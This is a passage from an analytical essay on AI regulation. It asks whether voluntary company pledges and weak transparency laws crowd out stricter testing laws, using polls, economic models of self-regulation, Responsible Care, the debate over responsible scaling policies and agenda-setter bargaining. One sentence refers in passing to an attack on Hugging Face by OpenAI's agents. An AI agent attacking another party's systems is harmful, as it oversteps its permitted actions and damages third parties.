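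Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether learning of an existing AI rule changes support for a stricter one. Researchers could run one cheaply using California's transparency law, and could also tell some participants what the law leaves out. Many participants would be hearing of the law for the first time. A law can't reassure people who haven't heard of it, and *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that public knowledge of even the European Union's AI Act is limited.

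The nearest substitute for direct evidence is a poll, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's was chosen by 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57 per cent when the alternative was unregulated data centres to 38 per cent when it was regulated ones.

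These falls are larger than most of those in the carbon tax experiments, but they measure something different. Hagmann's participants could adopt both policies, while voters in the poll had to pick one and so could not express support for standards now and a ban later. The AI Policy Institute reads the support for a ban as mostly a rejection of having no rules. If that is right, a law that people regard as adequate would remove much of the reason for wanting a ban. This reasoning applies less well to a law that people regard as inadequate. In the same poll, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22.

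*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of reassurance. In its experiment with 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation. The messages were about AI itself rather than any safeguard, but a voter who believes that a transparency law has made AI safe might well react the same way.

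Whether a safety law reassures people may depend on who proposed it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43 per cent of adults thought rules proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Such suspicion could stop a weak measure from reassuring anyone, and experiments on companies' voluntary programmes have tested this more directly.

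### From survey answers to political pressure

If a transparency law reduced support for testing by as much as the green-energy default reduced support for the carbon tax, a majority would still favour testing. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 71 per cent of voters supported mandatory safety testing before release, and a fall of 8 to 19 points would leave between 52 and 63 per cent. Congress had not passed a testing law with support at 71 per cent, so something other than the size of the majority must be preventing one, and losing part of that majority might change very little.

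Public support for regulating AI seems to hold up against counterarguments. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, told 1,202 adults that regulation might harm innovation, and most Republicans and most Democrats still favoured five proposals for regulating AI. But broad approval gives legislators little guidance on which law to pass. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to compare hypothetical regulations with randomly varied features. People strongly preferred regulations that put safety ahead of innovation, by 12 percentage points. Their preference for government authority over self-regulation by companies was only about a quarter as large. Even the less popular options scored above the middle of the scale, so a legislator who passes a weak law can fairly claim that the public approves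 of it.

Supporting a policy also differs from treating it as a priority. Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022) make this distinction for climate policy, noting that governments have limited budgets and time and must rank issues against one another. A voter can favour AI testing all her life without ever basing her vote on it. A weak law might leave her opinion of testing unchanged but move AI from third to tenth on her list of concerns, and a survey that asks only whether she supports testing would miss that change. Surveys can therefore understate crowding out as well as exaggerate it.

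There may not be much public pressure to lose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about harms closer to home, such as losing a job. A disaster could change that far more than any transparency law. Until one happens, most of the pressure for testing probably comes from a small number of campaigners, donors and legislative staff, so their conclusions about a weak law matter more than the average voter's. Their experience with policy may not stop them from overestimating what a weak law does. In the carbon tax experiments, support for the tax fell by 17 points among the policy graduates, almost exactly as much as among everyone else.

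## How voluntary commitments can forestall binding rules

Companies can also reduce the demand for a law by promising to do part of what it would require. Suppose a frontier developer announces that it will let outside experts examine its models before release. Advocates then have less to gain from a compulsory testing law, and senators who never wanted to vote on one have a reason to wait. If demand falls far enough, the promise forestalls the law, even if it is much weaker than the law would have been.

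### What a company has to offer

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can forestall a law. Companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. Consumers who would benefit from a law then decide whether to organise for one, weighing the cost of organising against what the law would add to the companies' own restraint. The companies therefore only have to do enough that the additional benefit of a law isn't worth that cost.

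Suppose, using invented figures, that a coalition of campaign groups values a testing law at $100 million, and that a campaign for it would cost $30 million and have a 50 per cent chance of success. If the companies do nothing, the campaign is worth $20 million on average (half of $100 million, less the cost), so the coalition goes ahead. If the companies voluntarily do something worth $40 million to the coalition, the law would add only $60 million. A 50 per cent chance of gaining that is worth $30 million, which only covers the cost of the campaign, so the coalition does not campaign. The companies have forestalled the law by providing 40 per cent of its value. If the campaign cost $45 million, they would need to provide only 10 per cent.

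The coalition gains from this, since it gets $40 million for certain instead of $20 million on average. The companies deter campaigners by making them better off, whereas in most economic models of this kind a company keeps a rival out of its market by making entry unattractive. The companies gain too, or they wouldn't have made the offer, and nobody has to pay for a campaign or an inspectorate.

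Society can still lose if the coalition overestimates the promise. If the coalition thinks the promise is worth $40 million but it is worth only $10 million, campaigning would have been the better choice. Society can also lose if the coalition represents only some of the people the law would protect. Suppose the law would be worth another $400 million to people who don't belong to any campaign group. The promise, at 40 per cent of the law's value, gives everyone together $200 million, whereas without the promise, a campaign would have given them $220 million on average after its cost. (Both figures leave out what the companies spend.) This problem seems serious for AI, because a catastrophe could harm billions of people who have never heard of the bill.

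To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their toxic releases when the threat increased. This is decent evidence that companies restrain themselves because they fear regulation, but it doesn't show how often their restraint prevented a law that would otherwise have passed.

### Activists, regulators and delay

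A voluntary commitment can do harm even when it is as good as a law, because everyone may spend years waiting for it. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2015) study a company, a regulator and a group of activists who can each act at any time. The company can permanently regulate itself, or the regulator can impose rules. The company and the regulator both prefer self-regulation to public rules, which bring paperwork for the company and monitoring costs for the regulator. But the company would rather have no restrictions.

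The regulator waits if it expects the company to act soon, but the company does nothing if it expects the regulator to wait. Neither can therefore follow a predictable plan. In equilibrium, each acts with a constant probability per unit of time, just high enough to leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

Suppose, for example, that regulation is worth $10 million a year to the regulator, but monitoring costs it $2 million a year. Waiting therefore costs the regulator $8 million a year. If the company regulates itself first, the regulator saves $2 million every year from then on, which is worth $40 million today at a discount rate of 5 per cent. The regulator is willing to wait as long as the company has at least about a 20 per cent chance of acting each year (8 divided by 40).

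Self-regulation would cost the company $4 million a year. Public regulation would add $2 million a year in paperwork, which has a present value of $40 million. The company is willing to delay self-regulating as long as the regulator's chance of acting is no more than about 10 per cent per year (4 divided by 40). The company's and the regulator's rates of acting add up to 30 per cent a year, so the average wait is about three years and four months, and the regulator imposes the rules in a third of cases.

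The company acts at the rate *r*(*s* − *q*)/*q* and the regulator at the rate *rc*/*k*, where *r* is the discount rate, *s* the value of regulation to the regulator, *q* its monitoring cost, *c* the company's cost of regulating itself and *k* the extra cost of public rules. If monitoring cost $4 million rather than $2 million, the company's rate would fall to 7.5 per cent and the average wait would rise to nearly six years. Oddly, public regulation would also become the more likely outcome, at 57 per cent, because the company exploits the regulator's reluctance to act.

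Waiting leaves the regulator no better or worse off than imposing rules on the first day, which is what it would do if the company could not regulate itself. The company saves the cost of the paperwork. The activists, who in this model care only about when the rules arrive, lose about 14 per cent of what immediate regulation would have given them.

Without a regulator, the effects are reversed. The option of self-regulation then helps the activists and costs the company money, since otherwise there would be no restrictions at all. The activists can only boycott, and the company may give in to end or prevent a boycott. When Greenpeace organised a boycott of Shell in 1995 over its plan to sink an old oil storage platform, sales at its German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 per cent and Shell gave in after two months. With a regulator, a boycott works mainly by making public rules more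 likely. Years of boycotts failed to get a credible promise from Nestlé about how it marketed infant formula, but India's government effectively banned infant formula promotions in 2003.

In a later summary, *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive*, Egorov and Harstad (2018) expect boycotts to be rare in industries with few competitors, where a regulator is more likely to settle the matter. Few companies can train frontier models, so by this reasoning boycotts would be a poor substitute for law. But many users can switch chatbots in a minute, so AI doesn't fit either category very well.

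How much a pledge harms the advocate's cause therefore depends on whether Congress or an agency would otherwise act. If neither would, the pledge forestalls nothing and is probably the best protection available. As a federal testing law becomes more likely, the same pledge harms her cause more. Egorov and Harstad's model probably understates this harm because it relies on two assumptions that don't fit AI pledges well: that self-regulation gives activists exactly the same benefit as public rules, and that the company can never go back on it.

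A company may also promise only enough to block legislation. In a model by David Baron, which Egorov and Harstad summarise, a company meets the government's demands only up to the point where any attempt to go further would end in gridlock. A developer that needs to satisfy only the few senators whose votes would decide a testing bill can promise much less than one that has to satisfy the public.

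### How people respond to companies' promises

The carbon tax experiments tested a rival government policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether promises by companies have a similar effect. Its experiments measured how voters, activists and government officials, who demand environmental laws or can help to make them, responded when companies ran voluntary environmental programmes. The Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists. The experiments covered possible regulations on six environmental issues, including a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks.

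Malhotra and colleagues report that fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effects were strongest when every company in an industry took part.

Some of this effect is reasonable. If companies have dealt with part of a problem, a law would achieve less, so someone who cares only about pollution should support it somewhat less strongly. But if a modest programme is enough to weaken demand for a law, a company that wants to avoid one has little reason to offer more, provided its competitors join in.

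The result for officials matters most for whether commitments forestall rules, because an official who loses interest can stop work on a rule without any change in public opinion. The result for activists is more surprising, since one might expect them to be hard to reassure. In a real campaign, though, unlike in the experiment, activists would also hear from colleagues who think the companies' programme is inadequate.

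Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, reached a different result. In two studies, they examined whether people become more or less willing to make practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs compulsory after companies adopt them. People might decide that companies are already handling the problem, or they might notice that it needs regulating. Dana and Nadler found that company announcements can increase support for legislation, although the effect depends on a person's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

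The two sets of results may be compatible, because the laws differed. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to do what some companies already did voluntarily. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws stricter than the companies' own programmes. A voluntary practice may well show people that a rule is affordable and make it seem normal, while making anything stricter look unnecessary. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies differed in other ways.

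If it is right, promises by AI companies to publish safety frameworks should make it easier to pass a transparency law that requires such frameworks, but harder to pass a law that requires outside testing, which could be the measure the advocate really wants.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The best-studied voluntary programme is Responsible Care, from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and people who lived away from chemical plants didn't distinguish between companies. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the large companies realised they couldn't repair their reputations on their own. In 1989 their trade association created Responsible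 Care and made joining it a condition of membership.

The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. They agreed to ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures and specialists a company had to have, but not how much it had to reduce its pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could in principle meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices.

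Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on meetings at which chief executives with poor records might feel embarrassed, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

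Supporters of self-regulation argue that embarrassment can be enough to make companies keep their commitments. They add that companies learn better methods from each other, and that managers may come to care about standards they first adopted for show. Critics reply that a programme without penalties attracts companies with something to hide and lets them do nothing after they join. Membership can then make it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

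King and Lenox concluded that opportunism had overcome the pressure to conform. In one of their statistical models, members reduced pollution more slowly than other companies. Another model compared the same plants before and after their membership status changed. There, membership had no significant effect, but the estimate was imprecise because few plants changed status.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later studied 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, so the researchers had to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of company that joins. They did this using local rules. A company that has to clean up one plant because of a local rule finds it cheaper to join, and joining makes all its other plants members too. The rule doesn't directly affect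 pollution at those other plants, so researchers can use it to isolate the effect of membership. This works only if cleaning up one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the others, which they checked with statistical tests.

They found no reduction in pollution per employee at members' plants compared with similar plants elsewhere. In several versions of the analysis, the programme raised members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 7 to 9 per cent. The average plant was reducing this pollution by about 6 per cent a year, so joining offset more than a year of reductions. In the raw figures, though, pollution fell by 11.8 per cent a year for members and 2.6 per cent a year for everyone else. An official who saw only those figures could easily have concluded that self-regulation worked.

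Evidence that the programme was weak doesn't show that it forestalled regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite work by the political scientist Michael Givel, who used the trade association's confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort meant to stave off regulation. The documents may show what the association wanted, but not whether it succeeded. In 1990, a year after the programme began, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require stricter controls on hazardous air pollutants, including those from chemical plants. Responsible Care evidently didn't prevent that law, although it may have weakened it or prevented others.

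Nash, in a chapter for the National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or think inherently unsafe. Legislators are also most likely to regulate those industries, so a new law that follows a voluntary code may have the same cause as the code rather than result from it.

The nuclear power industry shows what a voluntary programme can add when a regulator backs it. The industry's association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects members' plants. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Chemical companies faced no comparable threat of regulatory action under Responsible Care.

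### The pledges AI companies have made

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models internally and externally before release and protecting their weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score can mean that a company did the work without disclosing it, which is plausible for security. Even then, nobody outside the company can confirm that it kept its promise, as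 in the early years of Responsible Care.

Three months after the first companies signed pledges, President Biden issued an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. The pledges had clearly not satisfied the White House, and they may have made the order easier to write. But the same officials wanted both, so the order might have come without the pledges. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress passed no general AI safety law in those years, which fits the idea that the pledges reduced pressure for one. But Congress could easily have passed none even without the pledges.

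### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

In September 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, an early form of safety framework. It listed dangerous capabilities that future models might have and the safeguards that each would require. If a model reached one of those capabilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. The following month, people working on AI safety publicly debated whether such policies would lead to regulation or take its place.

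Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, made the case for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Calls for an immediate pause in AI development usually don't specify what would have to happen before the pause could end. A scaling policy ties the pause to a particular danger and specifies what the developer must do before resuming development. Hubinger thought companies could therefore accept such a policy early, and governments could later require it of everyone.

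Paul Christiano, who had helped to refine the idea, was more cautious in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He didn't think voluntary policies could replace regulation, because some developers wouldn't adopt them and nobody would adequately supervise those that did. He supported them partly because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely by giving outsiders something specific to criticise and improve. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

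In reply, Siméon Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) compared Anthropic's policy with how other industries manage risk and objected that the policy didn't say how much risk was acceptable. Without a stated limit, a company can always claim that its risk is acceptable. Campos also thought the name was misleading, because it suggested to policymakers that scaling up could go ahead responsibly when nobody had shown that it could. He thought the policies might do harm because they sounded competent.

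Campos and Christiano agreed that voluntary policies weren't enough but disagreed about what legislators would do after reading one. Later events partly support both views. California's SB 53 made safety frameworks mandatory, much as Hubinger and Christiano had hoped. But the law also resembles those Dana and Nadler studied, because it requires everyone to do roughly what leading companies were already doing.

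Anthropic's pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards fared worse, and the company removed it in a February 2026 rewrite of its policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But this problem was foreseeable in 2023, and it is a good argument for a law that binds all the competitors at once. Anyone who put off campaigning for such a law because of Anthropic's pledge lost more than two years.

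No legislator seems to have cited that pledge as the reason for dropping a bill. One company's pledge would also be a fairly weak way to forestall a law if voluntary programmes reassure people most when the whole industry joins, as Malhotra and colleagues found.

### The White House Accord and calls for mandatory rules

The accord of September 2026 looks better suited to forestalling a law. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories, a group that includes most of the leading American developers. With such wide membership, the accord is close to the kind of voluntary programme that most weakened demand for regulation in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. The companies also agreed to outside audits, which sound much like the mandatory testing that the advocate wants, so a senator could easily tell her that the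 companies are already doing it.

The accord has not stopped stricter proposals so far, since the House bill for National Security Agency reviews appeared about two months later. The bill's sponsors may be unusually determined, though, and the accord's effect on less committed members will be clearer when they have to vote. The accord could also help a testing law pass if the audits find serious problems and the companies have to publish them. If the auditors report only to the companies' boards, the public will learn little from the audits.

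Developers have also asked for binding rules, which counts against the view that they make voluntary commitments only to avoid regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most powerful models. Less than three weeks before OpenAI signed the accord, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that the company was calling for mandatory national regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed.

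Some of this support is probably sincere, since many people at these companies are worried about what they are building. Self-interest could also explain it. Egorov and Harstad describe a model by Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant in which activists force one company to cut its emissions. The company then wants its competitors to bear the same cost, so it supports regulation it once would have opposed. A developer that already pays for safety testing could similarly gain from a law that makes its rivals pay too. If so, advocates can use a company's pledge to recruit it as an ally, whatever its motives.

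But a company can support regulation in general and still oppose each bill that would change what it does. OpenAI opposed the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, a year after Altman had asked the Senate for licensing. A company may also want a national law mainly because it would replace stricter state ones. Its position on a particular bill is therefore more informative than a speech, especially if the bill would require something the company doesn't already do. The advocate could ask the six companies that signed the accord to support a bill making its outside audits compulsory, with penalties for failing them. If they agree, the accord will have been a step toward binding rules. Any company that refuses will have to explain why it objects to being legally required to do what it has already promised.

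## Legislative windows and the bargain after a weak law

Even with public support and some companies as allies, the advocate can get a testing law only while Congress is willing to work on AI. Political scientists use the term *policy window* for a short period in which a major law on a subject can pass. The idea comes from John Kingdon's 1984 study of how issues reach the American government's agenda. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews Kingdon's account and other scholars' revisions of it.

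Kingdon described three streams that usually flow separately. People come to see a situation as a problem that the government should solve. Experts and officials work out proposals, often for years without attention. Elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A window opens when the three come together. Attention often moves to another subject before anyone can write a law from scratch, so it helps to have a finished bill ready.

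Only some disasters open a legislative window. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that a disaster's effect depends partly on how clear its causes and harms are and whether organised groups are ready to act. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had a fairly clear cause, and groups such as ARI were ready to use it, but it did little harm that an ordinary voter would notice.

Some later scholars distinguish an agenda window, in which a problem and a solution come together in a proposal, from a decision window, in which the proposal's supporters try to get it adopted. Party seat counts and vetoes matter mostly in the decision window. As of the end of 2026, AI testing has passed through the agenda window, since the bill for National Security Agency reviews has sponsors in both parties. It's much less clear whether a decision window is open, because the president dislikes regulation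 and Congress lacks the votes to override his veto.

### Why Congress may not come back to AI soon

Frech counts time among the scarcest resources in any legislature. Much of Congress's time is already committed. Adler and Wilkerson (2013) point out in *Agenda Setting in a Problem-Solving Legislature* that Congress has to renew expiring programmes and respond to outside events, and that these compulsory issues displace others. A bill can fail without anyone voting against it if its sponsors never get it onto the calendar.

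Most bills also join the queue early. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) reports that between 1974 and 2013 members introduced about 35 per cent of a two-year Congress's bills in its first four months and almost 70 per cent in its first year. An advocate who starts drafting a testing bill in the autumn of 2027 will probably be too late for the Congress that begins that January.

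If Congress passes the transparency bill in early 2027, its members may feel they have dealt with AI and move on to something else. But passing it could also make further AI laws easier to write. DeGolia (2014), in *Clustered Policy Attention and Punctuated Equilibrium*, argues that a legislator who has learned enough to write a law on air pollution can more easily write one on water pollution. Staff who have spent a year learning how developers test their models could likewise reuse that knowledge in a testing bill. DeGolia relies on correlations between public concern, congressional hearings and laws, so the paper can't show which effect is larger.

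If Congress does come back to AI, the transparency law will be the existing law, and everyone will compare the testing bill with it instead of with having no law. This changes what the advocate can get, even if nobody has lost interest in AI.

### The agenda-setter model

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how existing policy affects this kind of bargain. They studied local referendums on public spending. An official they call the agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can only approve or reject it. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the setter doesn't control.

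If the fallback is zero, rejecting the budget could close the schools, so voters may approve far more spending than they want. If the fallback is a modest budget, they can safely reject an extravagant one. As long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, a higher fallback never increases the budget the setter can get approved, and usually reduces it.

The same reasoning applies to any law that needs a veto player's consent. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) uses a simple model in which people prefer whichever policy is closer to their ideal. Suppose AI laws run from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest rules anyone has proposed). The advocate's ideal is 8, and a moderate senator with the deciding vote has an ideal of 3.

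With no law in force, policy is 3 points short of the senator's ideal. He will accept any bill that leaves it no further away than that, so he accepts anything up to 6. If a weak law at 2 is already in force, policy is only 1 point short, and he accepts nothing stricter than 4. In general, if current law is at *q* and a veto player's ideal *v* is above it, the strictest acceptable bill is 2*v* − *q*, so each point of strictness in the weak law lowers that limit by one point.

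The weak law therefore protects the senator, because without it the advocate could make him choose between no rules and rules twice as strict as he wants. If everyone knows what everyone else wants, refusing 6 in the hope of a better offer wouldn't help him. Cameron and McCarty describe work by David Primo showing that repeated offers then lead to the same result as a single one. The senator can't force the advocate to offer less, and each refusal leaves him with no law for longer.

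Real senators are harder to predict. They care about more than one dimension of a bill, other members can propose amendments, and a senator may vote against a bill he mildly prefers because a donor opposes it. Still, Cameron and McCarty report that many predictions of veto-bargaining models have found systematic support in various institutions. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than the exact numbers, which depend on the assumption that the senator dislikes laxity and strictness equally.

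### When to accept a weak offer

Suppose an opponent of strong rules now controls the agenda and offers a law at 2. The advocate's allies have enough votes to defeat it, but doing so would leave no AI law for the time being. A later window opens with probability *p*, and the advocate's side will control the agenda then. The later period counts *w* times as much as the present, perhaps because it lasts longer or because AI will be more dangerous by then.

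The advocate gains equally from each extra point of strictness up to 8, so the strictness of the law in force can stand for its value to her in each period. If her allies accept the offer, she gets 2 now. Later she gets 4 if the window opens and 2 if it doesn't. The total is

2 + *w*[4*p* + 2(1 − *p*)] = 2 + 2*w* + 2*wp*.

If they wait, she gets nothing now, and later she gets 6 if the window opens and nothing otherwise, for a total of 6*wp*. Accepting is better when 2 + 2*w* + 2*wp* is greater than 6*wp*, which simplifies to

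*p* < (1 + *w*)/(2*w*).

The right-hand side equals ½ + 1/(2*w*), so it is always more than one half. If the later period counts three times as much as the present, she should accept unless the chance of a window is above 67 per cent. Even if it counts ten times as much, the threshold is still 55 per cent. If the two periods count equally, waiting is never better.

The threshold exceeds one half because, with the weak law, she gains 2 points later if no window opens and loses 2 points if one does. At even odds these cancel out, and she still has the 2 points from the present. The size of the offer doesn't affect the threshold as long as the offer is no higher than the senator's ideal, since the gains and losses grow together. But a law at exactly 3 would give the senator everything he wants, so he would then refuse any change.

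This calculation assumes that the weak law doesn't affect the chance of a later window. Suppose *w* is 3 and the chance of a later window is 60 per cent if she waits. Accepting is then worth 11.6 and waiting 10.8. But if passing the weak law would reduce that chance below about 47 per cent, because Congress thinks it has dealt with AI, she should refuse. The two kinds of displacement can therefore reinforce each other, and fairly modest crowding out can reverse her decision.

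She can learn something about the opponent from the offer. If the opponent wants no rules and judges the odds as she does, the opponent loses whatever she gains. The opponent would then offer a weak law only when *p* is above the threshold, which is when she should refuse it.

The advocate and the opponent can both gain from a deal if the opponent especially fears a strict law. Suppose the opponent's loss grows with the square of strictness, *w* is 3 and *p* is 50 per cent. The opponent loses 54 on average (3 × ½ × 36) by making no offer, and 34 by offering 2. The advocate gets 11 from accepting and 9 from waiting, so she should take the offer even though it comes from someone trying to block her.

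### What a disaster or an expiry date changes

A weak law does less damage if the next window opens because of a disaster that changes what the veto player wants. The table gives the strictness of the law that the advocate can get in a later window, given that she never proposes more than 8:

| Law already in force | Senator's ideal is 3 | Senator's ideal is 4 | Senator's ideal is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
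| None (0) | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Weak law (2) | 4 | 6 | 8 |

If a disaster moves the senator's ideal to 5, he would accept up to 10 with no law in force and up to 8 with the weak law. The advocate gets 8 either way, so the weak law does not hurt her. If a smaller scare moves his ideal only to 4, the weak law still lowers her result by 2 points, from 8 to 6.

This can change her decision. Suppose again that *w* is 3 and the chance of a later window is 80 per cent. If the senator's ideal stays at 3, waiting is worth 14.4 and accepting 12.8, so she waits. If half of that chance comes from a disaster that would move his ideal to 5, waiting is worth 16.8 and accepting 17.6, so she accepts. People who expect strong AI laws only after a catastrophe therefore have little reason to fear weak ones now, unless a weak law would make the senator less likely to change his mind.

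A weak transparency law could itself change his mind, for instance if the incident reports it requires alarm him. If his ideal moves from 3 to 4, the strictest bill he'll accept rises from 4 to 6, which is what the advocate could have got with no law. If the reports move his ideal past 4, the advocate can get a stricter bill than would have been possible without the law.

She could also ask for the weak law to expire. If a law at 2 lapses before the later period begins, the senator again compares her bill with no law, and he again accepts up to 6. The expiry date would also give Congress a reason to return to AI, as it does with other expiring programmes. But if no window opens, the country is left with no law. In this example an expiring law is better than a permanent one when the chance of a window is above 50 per cent, and it is always better than waiting. An expiry date would be risky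 in practice because opponents who control the calendar could let the law lapse by doing nothing.

Signé describes what some political scientists call "salami tactics", in which reformers break a large change into small steps. In the agenda-setter model, this fails with a senator who knows what he wants. If the advocate starts with a law at 2, she can reach 4 with her next step but go no further, while a single bill could have reached 6. Small steps work better when legislators don't see where they lead, or when legislators' views change along the way.

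### Small reforms that block large ones

Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote. Buisseret and Bernhardt ask what a politician should propose when the law passed now becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. In their model, an election before that negotiation may transfer control of the agenda from a supporter of reform to an opponent, or the reverse, and may bring in a veto player who is more or less favourable to reform.

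If the future proposer and the future veto player are likely to disagree on a direction, nothing will pass later, so today's proposer should take as much as possible. If they are likely to agree, today's proposer has a reason to hold back.

As a result, an opponent of reform may propose more of it before the election than a supporter would. This can happen if supporters will probably control the agenda afterward, the veto player will probably also want more reform then, and both sides care enough about the future. The opponent accepts some reform now to prevent a larger reform later, while the supporter waits for a better bargain.

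The advocate could face the same choice as the supporter. Suppose she controls the agenda now, and she knows that the deciding senator's ideal is 3 and his successor's will be 5. She could get a law at 6 today, but the successor would then refuse anything stricter. If she proposes only 2, she can get 8 from the successor. The modest law gives her 2 now and 8 later, instead of 6 in both periods, so she should choose it as preparation for the stricter law if the later period counts more than twice as much as the present.

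She might also hold back because she fears a reversal. A senator with an ideal of 3 who faces a law at 6 would accept full repeal, at 0, because 0 and 6 are equally far from what he wants. He would never agree to weaken a law at 2, which is already weaker than he wants. Strict laws passed under unusually favourable conditions may therefore be fragile. The advocate's stricter allies tend to leave out this argument for modest laws.

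Buisseret and Bernhardt take their examples from British history. In 1867 a Conservative government gave many working-class men the vote, and one historian they cite thinks the concession postponed further reform for nearly 20 years. In 1958 another Conservative government allowed people without hereditary titles to join the House of Lords. The Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, complained that this gave the chamber a "cloak of respectability" while leaving its powers unchanged. Forty years later a Conservative MP, Andrew Tyrie, wrote that such reforms had protected the Lords from people who wanted to abolish it.

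Tyrie's remark is better evidence than most because it comes from the side that gained. But it is a judgment made decades later, and it doesn't show that Labour would have abolished the chamber.

The same history also shows the risk of holding out. In 1969 a Labour government tried to restrict the voting rights of hereditary peers. Left-wing Labour members who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat the bill, partly because they thought reform would make the chamber more legitimate. Most hereditary peers kept their seats until 1999, and Parliament has still not abolished the chamber.

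American climate campaigners faced a similar choice in 2009, when the House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. A grassroots coalition called TheClean.org opposed it, asking how anyone would mobilise the public for the next steps once the president had signed "landmark" legislation. The Senate never passed the bill. Congress did not pass a climate law of comparable ambition until 2022, and that one relied on subsidies instead of a cap. TheClean.org didn't cause the bill's defeat, but the 13-year gap suggests that the next window can take much longer to open than campaigners expect.

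These examples show that politicians and campaigners think this way, but not how often they are right, since Buisseret and Bernhardt chose cases to illustrate their theory and did not test it on a larger sample. They also assume that a law doesn't change people's underlying preferences or who wins the next election, so their model leaves out the main way a weak law could become a stepping stone.

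### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed them to continue testing underground. Campaigners had wanted a ban on all tests, and the three governments had been negotiating over one since 1958.

The main obstacle was inspection. Instruments at the time couldn't reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering two or three.

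Splitting the small gap between the two sides would still have left them to agree how inspections would work, such as how large an area inspectors could search. President Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty. He won over his military chiefs and doubtful senators partly by promising to continue an active programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the partial treaty by 80 votes to 19. A comprehensive ban would have ruled out that promise, so Kennedy might not have had the votes for one even if Khrushchev had accepted more inspections.

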